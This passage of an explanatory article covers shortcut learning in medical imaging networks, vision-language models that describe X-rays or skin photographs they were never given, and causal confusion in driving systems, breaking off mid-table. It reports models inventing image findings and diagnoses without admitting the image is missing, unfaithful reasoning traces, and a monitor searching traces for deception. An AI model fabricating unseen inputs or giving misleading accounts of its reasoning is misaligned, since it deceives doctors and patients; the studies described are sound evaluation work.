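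When COVID-19 appeared, developers had few X-rays of patients with the disease, so many combined a small set of positive images with an older, much larger set of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and took their negative images from the NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used.

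Merging the collections created the confounding. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on a marker or the cropping of the picture, also separated the sick from the healthy. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding. In an article by their computer science school, the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek explained that techniques for weakening milder associations fail when the association is perfect. The source of the positive images included no healthy patients, so the data cannot show what a healthy patient's image from that source would look like.

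For an external test, DeGrave and colleagues used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images and 96,270 negative ones. The networks trained on the merged collection lost half their predictive performance on these images. They expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, because both collections came from the same region and research team, but these networks also did well on their own test images and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

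The researchers tested some other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not cause it. Another possibility was that the positive images taken from papers showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

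To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. A heat map shows where an influential feature is but not what about that place matters. They therefore also used a generative adversarial network, in which one network edits images and another is trained to tell the edited images from real ones. They trained one editor to make negative images look positive and another to do the reverse. Applying both in turn had to restore the original image, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

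The editors made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. These edits showed how the collections differed, though a classifier need not use every difference. When the researchers ran their COVID-19 classifiers on the edited images, their outputs reliably changed, so the edits included most of what the classifiers relied on.

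Finally, the researchers changed one cue at a time by hand, leaving the lungs unaltered. In one pair of images, they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

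External validation exposed only some of the shortcuts, because others were present in both datasets. Patients' shoulders were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both the Spanish data and the merged collection. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could score above chance on both by recognising men. As in the equal-predictions argument, more test data do not help as long as the shortcut and the disease keep occurring together.

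DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half the performance disappeared in their external test, which partly supports this conclusion. They showed that shortcuts could account for some of the remaining half, but did not measure how much.

A doctor using such a network would expect a positive result to mean that the lungs looked diseased. DeGrave told the Allen School that a network might instead detect that the patient is old and raise the probability of disease. The association could be real, but the doctor already knows the patient's age and would be counting it twice. At least one model the study criticised, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

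### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In both of these studies, the disease does show up on X-rays, so separating its genuine signs from the shortcuts took further work. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a health system in New Hampshire, avoided this difficulty by choosing traits that knee X-rays cannot show. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a national arthritis study and trained networks to predict whether the patients abstained from beer or from refried beans.

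Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the predictions were surprisingly accurate. The networks relied on details such as the type of X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Eating habits vary between regions, so recognising the clinic helps a network predict the patient's diet.

The researchers tried to remove these cues but had only marginal success. Brandon Hill, a co-author, said that a network prevented from using one cue would learn another that it had previously ignored. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

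Other laboratories can use the same idea as a control. Suppose a team finds that knee X-rays predict which patients will later develop depression, with an AUROC of 0.70. If the same images and training procedure predict bean-eating with an AUROC of 0.68, the team has little reason to believe that it has found a link between knees and depression. The control is imperfect because a knee X-ray may give clues to a person's age, sex or weight, which are associated with diet. A network could therefore predict bean-eating partly from these traits, without detecting any effect of beans on the knee.

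### Hiding the diseased region

For *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

An ablation test, one of the simplest checks, hides the part of the image a doctor would need. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran such a test on 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish hospital that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative images. Using computer-drawn outlines of the lungs, they made four altered copies of the collection. Two copies had the lungs blacked out, one along the exact outline and one with a rectangle, since the outline alone could reveal the shape of the lungs. The other two showed only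 the lungs, again along the outline or in a rectangle. They trained a network on each copy and on the original images, and tested every network on every version.

Networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia even when a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing. Without seeing the lungs, they should have done little better than guessing. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the image outside the rectangle held other clues.

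That result shows that the collection contains shortcuts. To find out whether the network trained on complete images uses them, the researchers tested it on the altered copies. For all five conditions they studied, it did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. Some of this difference may arise because the network had not been trained on images of lungs against a black background.

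Hiding the lungs can also leave real signs of disease visible, because fluid may extend past the lung outline and an enlarged heart lies between the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the images. In those without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. But the resident also had difficulty with complete images, and often complained of not knowing the direction of the X-ray beam, so this result is weaker evidence about the networks than it seems.

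The researchers repeated the test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, using networks to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the hollow at its centre with the whole disc. When the disc was hidden, the AUROC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. It rose to 0.78 when only the disc was visible and the cut-out followed its outline. By this test, the networks were using the right evidence, although masking can miss a shortcut inside the region that matters.

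Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the cut-out for only one group, either the healthy patients or those with glaucoma. After the smallest enlargement, the network trained on discs alone separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma and varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could do worse for some groups of patients. Enlarging a cut-out is not quite the same as enlarging a disc, but the experiment shows that the network responded strongly to size. A heat map highlighting the disc would have looked reassuring.

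### Adding a finding to a real X-ray

Masking removes a whole region at once, but image generators now let a researcher add or remove one sign of disease and leave the rest of the patient's image alone. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short written prompt such as "right upper lobe mass".

The test depends on the quality of the edits, so two radiology readers first examined 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because they appeared less reliably.

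Cooke and colleagues began their audit with X-rays that showed no disease. They added one finding to each image, ran both versions through four existing networks, and compared the scores for every other finding. Adding fluid in the lungs should raise the score for lung fluid but not for a hernia. In all four networks, adding one finding raised the scores for others. ElixrB, a large model trained for many uses, was among the worst. Adding an unrelated finding typically moved its pneumonia and lung-fluid scores up by 58 to 75 percentage points in the ranking of all images. Ark+, another large model, did best, though adding a lung mass still raised its scores for everything else. These networks seem to have learned, in part, that a patient with one abnormality is likely to have others.

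This could mislead a doctor who wants to know which disease a patient has. Such a network could score well on a test that mixes healthy and very ill patients but still be little help in telling pneumonia from a tumour.

The editing tool's own mistakes complicate the result. It often enlarged the heart when prompted for something else, in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A network that reported an enlarged heart in those images would have been correct. Some findings also occur together for medical reasons, so a radiologist who sees one may reasonably suspect the other. The tool may also leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see. The results are more convincing for pairs with no medical connection, such as fluid in the lungs and a hernia.

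Editing an X-ray tests only the feature that was changed. Adding a lung mass doesn't show whether the network recognises the scanner, and hiding the lungs shows that there are clues elsewhere but not what they are. Some researchers therefore build detectors for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences, though they could still have had shortcuts that nobody had built a detector for.

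Other detectors check whether the numbers that a network computes internally for each image reveal something like the patient's sex, even among patients with the same diagnosis. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of these detectors and found that they often disagreed. Three raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of the twelve detectors in that test to agree eliminated the false alarms. A correct alarm shows that the numbers contain the information, but the network's diagnosis may not depend on it.

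### Removing a shortcut

The most direct fix is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates in the data from the two hospitals, the model's score on X-rays from those hospitals fell, but its score on X-rays from Indiana rose.

Balancing requires both sick and healthy patients from every source, which the merged COVID-19 collections lacked. Researchers must also know which feature to balance, and the knee study suggests that a network may switch to another feature once that one is balanced.

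Edited images can supply some of the missing combinations. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on real NIH images and edited versions that contained an added finding. On new NIH images, its AUROC was higher than that of an existing network trained only on NIH images for all six findings, including fluid in the lungs, where it was 0.901 rather than 0.766. On Spanish images, it was higher for five of the six, by 0.01 to 0.11, but networks trained on several large collections of real images still did better on most findings. The network also learned a new shortcut from the edits. Because each edit added only one finding, the network reported a second disease too rarely in patients who already had one.

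Another approach is to repair the trained network. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure for this called Reveal2Revise. In one example, a network is trained to detect skin cancer from photographs in which sticking plasters appear mostly next to harmless moles. The network may then treat a plaster as evidence that a mole is harmless and miss a melanoma beside a plaster.

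The first step is to reveal the shortcut. Software groups the network's heat maps or internal features and picks out unusual ones, and a medical expert decides whether each reflects real evidence. The second step is to model it, starting from a few photographs with plasters and a few without. A layer of the network turns each photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *a(x)*. The researchers find a direction *h* in the space of those numbers that corresponds to the presence of a plaster, and give every photograph in the collection a score:

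score(*x*) = *h* · *a(x)*

A high score means the photograph probably contains a plaster. A person checks the highest-scoring photographs and corrects the labels, then the software recalculates *h* and the cycle repeats. This takes much less work than searching the whole collection by hand. The same direction can also produce a heat map that shows where the plaster is.

The third step is to revise the network so that its output depends less on the plaster, either by removing the direction *h* from its internal numbers or by training it further with a penalty for sensitivity to *h*. This penalty extends the one that Ross and colleagues applied to pixels. The last step is to test the network again. Pahde and colleagues report using this procedure to find and reduce shortcuts in skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some of the shortcuts were already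 in the data, and the researchers had inserted others.

The procedure is difficult to apply when the shortcut and the evidence overlap. A plaster can cover part of a mole, so hiding the plaster may also hide signs of disease. The network may represent the colours that indicate a melanoma together with natural differences in skin tone, so removing one could damage the other. A slight change in brightness between scanners is also a problem because it has no location to mark.

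Developers also have to choose among many repairs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five under conditions that are common in medicine, with little data and a shortcut that almost always matches the correct answer. Two don't use explanations of the network. One of these retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set of images, and the other trains the network to do as well as possible on whichever group of patients it handles worst. Another two remove or penalise an internal direction, as in Reveal2Revise. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates edited images that would change the network's answer and adds them to the training data with corrected labels.

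The methods that use explanations generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved performance most consistently. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful. Earlier benchmarks, which did not include it, gave mixed results, and ordinary training sometimes did as well as the special methods.

The other four methods require information about which images contain the shortcut, for at least part of the data. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain this information automatically by grouping heat maps, the technique that had exposed the padding around Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplanes. This worked poorly when the features were complex or very few images broke the pattern.

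The lack of such images also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. At the invented hospital A, where the scanner matched the diagnosis in 95% of images, only 25 of the 1,000 images showed a sick patient on the fixed scanner. If the hospital set aside 100 images at random for choosing between repairs, it could expect two or three of them to show such a patient. One extra correct answer would raise the measured accuracy for this group by 50 or 33 percentage points.

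## AI models that describe medical images they were never shown

Unlike the X-ray networks that recognised a scanner or a hospital, a vision-language model may not use the image at all. Such a model joins a language model to software that converts pictures into numbers the language model can process, so a doctor can attach an X-ray and ask in plain English whether it shows a fracture. The wording of the question often hints at the answer, and a language model trained on large amounts of medical text can use the hint.

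The most direct way to check whether a model uses an image is to remove it and ask the same question, which is an ablation of a whole input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were among the strongest available in late 2025. A good response would have pointed out that no image was attached, but the models more often described one.

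The Stanford University researchers call it the mirage effect when a model describes visual details it was never given, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is assuming an image exists. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail, such as an invented citation in an essay, to a task it has otherwise understood. In a mirage, the model wrongly assumes it was given an image, although its answer can still be correct.

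### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote a test called Phantom-0, which has 200 questions in 20 categories, including brain scans, bird photographs and licence plates. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question without an image. The only instruction they gave the model was to answer from the image if a question could also be read as general knowledge. GPT-5 then labelled a reply a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

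On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. These rates may be slightly too high, because under the scoring rule a reply that gave general advice without describing any image would also count as a mirage.

The replies were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and reported no abnormalities. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a large left-sided stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

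The researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces. In the companies' consumer chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a mole, a heart recording, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. The researchers tested only one model in this experiment, and they told it that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, both of which make an invented disease more likely.

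### Benchmark scores without the images

Developers usually support claims about a model's visual ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six such benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score for each combination:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 61.5% of the questions correctly on MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Without the images it answered 456 correctly, or 43.8%, so its mirage score, the share of accuracy it kept, was 71%. Across six benchmarks, the four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Mirage scores tended to be highest on medical benchmarks.

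A mirage score includes lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have five options, so GPT-5.1 would get 20% right by guessing at random, which would give it a mirage score of 33%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 80% accurate with images would have a mirage score of 63% if it guessed at random without them.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA do not fit this claim. The model answered 335 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, an improvement of 36.7 points. The two scores may come from different runs, but they suggest that at least one of the four models relied on images more than the averages imply.

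A text-only model provides the clearest evidence that a benchmark can be answered without its images. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the private test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, including some more than a hundred times its size, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

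This doesn't mean that a small language model can do a radiologist's job. The model had practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, and the radiologists had not. If the question writers tended to describe the true finding in more detail than the false ones, for example, a model could learn to choose the most detailed option. That wouldn't help it read a patient's X-ray, because there would be no list of four options to choose from.

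### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, both this way and by leaving out the image without mentioning it. The model's accuracy was lower on all three when it was told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

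The researchers propose that a model reasons cautiously from the obvious hints in a question when told to guess, but also draws on less visible patterns in how benchmark questions are written when it responds as if it had the image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation. But the instruction to guess also asked GPT-5.1 to write out a reason for its choice, which could have changed its answers. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism without observing it. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will keep some questions the model could have answered without the image.

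### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Every model first takes the test without images, and the researchers remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. On MicroVQA, B-Clean removed 802 of the 1,042 questions.

| Model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining 240, with images |
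|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The last column is not a reliable measure of the models' true visual ability. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so luck alone could remove about half the test. Whether a question is removed also depends on which other models take part. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 questions correctly with images, and about 661 of those were removed. It had answered only 335 correctly without images, so B-Clean removed at least 326 questions that this model got right only with the image.

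All three models also got the remaining questions wrong without images, so many of these questions have wording that suggests a wrong answer. A model that relies on the wording whenever it can't interpret an image will therefore tend to do worse than chance, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% when random guessing would give 20%. If questions with helpful wording also tend to have clearer images, the remaining questions have harder images.

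Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean supports only relative comparisons among the models used for the cleaning. Even these comparisons can be fragile. On two of the three benchmarks, two models swapped places in the ranking after cleaning, but they then differed by about ten questions on one benchmark and five on the other.

The researchers say they do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. Removing the images shows how much of a test a model can pass without them, but not what the model relied on when it had them. Sourget and colleagues' experiments with masked X-rays have the same limit.

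### Why training allows it

Training rewards a vision-language model for giving a high probability to the recorded answer, and a model can often do this without the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express the point as an equation. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, then for the best possible models of each kind:

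loss without the image − loss with the image = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the average information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "yes" a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits per question. A model that uses the image perfectly has a loss of zero. If the answers were split evenly between yes and no, the lowest average loss without the image would be 1 bit. Training on the lopsided question therefore rewards using the image less than a third as much as training on the evenly split one.

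Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a blank or unrelated image, so training doesn't penalise a model for inventing an answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it had seen the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something notable, so the most likely image would show a disease. This would explain the serious diagnoses that Gemini-3-Pro invented, but Ahmed and colleagues assumed it and did not measure it.

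### What a reasoning trace can show

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the answer. A trace that mentions a white patch in the lower left lung and then diagnoses pneumonia appears to show that the model examined the X-ray. It is good evidence of this only if the trace accurately reflects how the model produced the answer.

When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images, the models seldom mentioned relying on hints in the question. Instead, they described images that would justify their answers, and the researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those written with real images. The text-only model trained on ReXVQA also produced explanations comparable to the benchmark's own. A language model can learn from radiology reports how such reasoning normally reads and reproduce it without an X-ray. If a model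 writes the same reasoning trace with and without the image, a doctor can't tell from the trace whether the model had the image.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model's reasoning was sound. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on clinical image challenges in which more than a third of the correct answers from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, came with a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misread the image. Models can also reach correct answers to science problems without a valid derivation.

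Traces can still expose some faults. OpenAI used a second model to search traces for signs of deception, such as a model claiming to have done something it had not. The *gpt 5 system card*, the safety report published with GPT-5, reports that this monitor caught an estimated 84% of deceptive conversations in an internal test, and that 81% of its alarms were correct. A trace that admits to guessing is useful evidence of a problem, but a fluent description of an image is much weaker evidence that there is none.

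When an image is present, you can't identify a mirage from the response alone. *Mirage Probes* describes a method that compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image, then tests whether the model's internal numbers reveal which responses are mirage-like. The comparison is only a proxy, since a model that used a normal X-ray properly may give the same answer as one that assumed the X-ray was normal.

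### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Replacing the image is a more informative test than removing it because the model still receives a real X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present. They then kept the question but substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was the same in one version of the test and the opposite in the other. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

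| System | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 0% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other three vision-language models used the image, but kept roughly half of their initially correct answers when the X-ray contradicted them.

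The RAD-DINO row suggests that those three ignored the image less than half the time. RAD-DINO is a conventional image classifier that receives no question text, yet it kept 40% of its answers. Some of the unchanged answers must therefore come from misreading the new X-ray, not from relying on the question.

The study also shows that the choice of questions can hide whether a model uses the image. A language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small-4. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding asked about was present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model was 10.4 points ahead of the text-only model in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases. On a separate set of 200 balanced cases, two radiologists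 scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Gemma-4-26B did not answer any questions about a finding when it received no image. It also declined 1,599 out of 1,852 times when it was shown a photograph of a cat instead of the X-ray. But when the X-ray was swapped for one showing the opposite, it kept nearly half of the answers it had originally got right. Recognising that an image is missing is a different skill from reading one, so a model that passes a test like Phantom-0 could still do badly on the swap test.

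Researchers can also change the text. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) tested four older medical models by giving them an image and two captions, one with a single medical term replaced at random. Most of the altered captions made no medical sense, but none of the models rejected them as reliably as the researchers expected.

### Training models to admit that an image is missing

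Developers can reduce mirages by training models on tasks with missing inputs. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, including questions about absent images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The company then tested models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with the images removed. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

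This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, which lists GPT-5 among the models with high mirage rates. The Stanford team asked about many kinds of images and tested models with their reasoning turned off or reduced. OpenAI's test closely resembled one of its training tasks, so the improvement may not fully carry over to X-rays or photographs of moles.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled blank. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that they are less likely than previous models to make up inputs. These tests cover missing inputs in general, so they give only a rough idea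 of how often the models would invent a medical image. They also don't show how well the models use an image they do receive.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten openly available models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. Before this training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, depending on the model, and afterwards for 3% to 18%. Blank images no longer caused any, and most remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

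The training also made the models refuse some valid images. When one model was trained four times from different random starting points, the four copies refused between 3.5% and 25% of them. Because the rate varied so much, a developer would need to test each trained copy before using it.

### A skin photograph that fails to upload

Suppose a clinic lets patients send photographs of moles through an app, and a vision-language model writes a short report on each for a doctor. Of the 10,000 submissions the clinic receives each month, 100 are missing the photograph because it failed to upload. The app still sends the model the patient's question and a line stating that one image is attached. These figures are invented, but the prompt is worded much like the one that led Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose melanoma without an image.

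If the model describes a mole it was never shown in 60% of these cases, the doctor receives 60 reports a month that are based on no photograph. When such a report suggests melanoma, a patient with a harmless mole gets a frightening message and takes up an urgent appointment. A report of a harmless mole could do more damage, because a patient who does have melanoma may wait months before seeking help again. The doctor has no reason to question either report, since both describe a mole's colour and border as the other reports do. The clinic's accuracy figures would not reveal the fault either, because the 60 reports are only 0.6% of the total.

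The simplest safeguard is for the app to confirm that it has received a readable photograph before it calls the model. This would stop all 100 cases, even if the model would have described a missing image. Relying only on a model trained to decline would be less certain, and at the refusal rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured, it would turn away between about 350 and 2,500 of the 9,900 patients whose photographs had arrived safely.

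Neither measure reliably catches a photograph filed under the wrong patient's name. The file is readable and shows a real mole, and Ahmed and colleagues' models failed to reject wrong images most often when the images were of the right kind. The clinic would have to match the photograph to the patient another way, such as showing it to the doctor beside the report and to the patient before sending it.

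## Driving systems that act on the wrong cue

Some driving systems that plan the car's path for the next few seconds also planned almost as well from blank camera images as from real ones in tests on recorded journeys. The car's speed and recent motion were usually enough to predict what the human driver did next.

### Learning to drive from recordings

Many driving systems are trained by imitation learning. Engineers record people driving, storing the sensor data from each moment with the action the driver took. A network then learns to predict the driver's action from the sensor data, much as an X-ray network learns to predict a diagnosis. This approach needs no written rules of the road, but the recordings don't include the driver's reasons. Unlike a diagnosis, which doesn't alter the next patient's X-ray, a driving system's action changes what its cameras capture a moment later.

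de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network sees the road and the dashboard, while a second sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver well. On the road, the second drives well and the first does not, because it has learned to brake when the light is on. It has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause.

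For example, suppose an engineer records 10,000 moments of driving, ten per second. The driver stops 20 times and holds the brake for five seconds each time. The light turns on and off a tenth of a second after the driver presses and releases the brake. A network that responds to the road might press and release the brake half a second later than the driver. It would be wrong at ten moments per stop, or 200 in all, for an accuracy of 98%. A network that copies the light would be wrong at only two moments per stop, one when the driver presses the brake and one when the driver releases it, for an accuracy of 99.6%.

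A network that relies on the light would again have an advantage on new recordings, because a human driver controls the light in those too. But when the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is already on, so the car misses all 20 stops. The moments when the human driver decided to stop made up only 0.2% of the test.

The extra information was accurate and made the driver's actions easier to predict, which lowered the test error. But this way of predicting works only while someone else is driving, so relying on it made the car more dangerous.

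### Changing the cue

To tell the cause from the effect, someone has to change the light without touching the brake. A human driver carries on if the light comes on while the road is empty, and still brakes for a pedestrian who steps out while the light is covered.

de Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a search. They described each situation as a list of features, *X*, and trained one network to act with any combination of them hidden:

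action = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

Here *G* is a list of ones and zeros marking which features the network may use, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, which sets the other features to zero. The researchers ran the network with different versions of *G* and recorded the total score each time. With 30 features there are about a billion versions, too many to try, so they assumed that each feature helps or harms separately and used linear regression to estimate which ones raise the score.

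They tested this on simple control tasks and video games, including Pong, where they printed the player's previous move on the screen. A network trained with the printed move predicted the expert's play better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. The search brought its score back to the level of a comparable network trained without the printed move. Asking an expert what to do in selected situations, instead of having the network play, helped in two simpler tasks but not in the video games.

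The researchers did not test their remedy on realistic driving, but they cite a driving experiment with the same symptom. In a near-photorealistic video game, a network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them. When it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the network without past positions, although the results varied widely between runs.

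*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as an unsolved hazard. In one common form, a network given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In another, a network given data from the recent past learns to repeat its last action. Each form has so far needed its own fix. The general remedy, which is expensive, is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the network gets into.

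### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testing the brake-light network on new recordings is an open-loop test because the system's output doesn't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions move the car, usually in a simulator, which changes its next input. Only the closed-loop test would show the car failing to brake.

Open-loop tests require few resources and use real traffic, which simulations may not reproduce accurately. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these tests can't measure how small errors build up or whether the car recovers from them. They can also penalise a safe path just because the recorded driver chose another, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

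In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined how much two leading planners, UniAD and VAD, gained from their cameras. Using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, they compared the planners with Ego-MLP, a small network without camera input. Ego-MLP receives only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "turn left". The table shows averages over paths planned one, two and three seconds ahead.

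| Planner | Distance from the driver's path | Collisions with other road users | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
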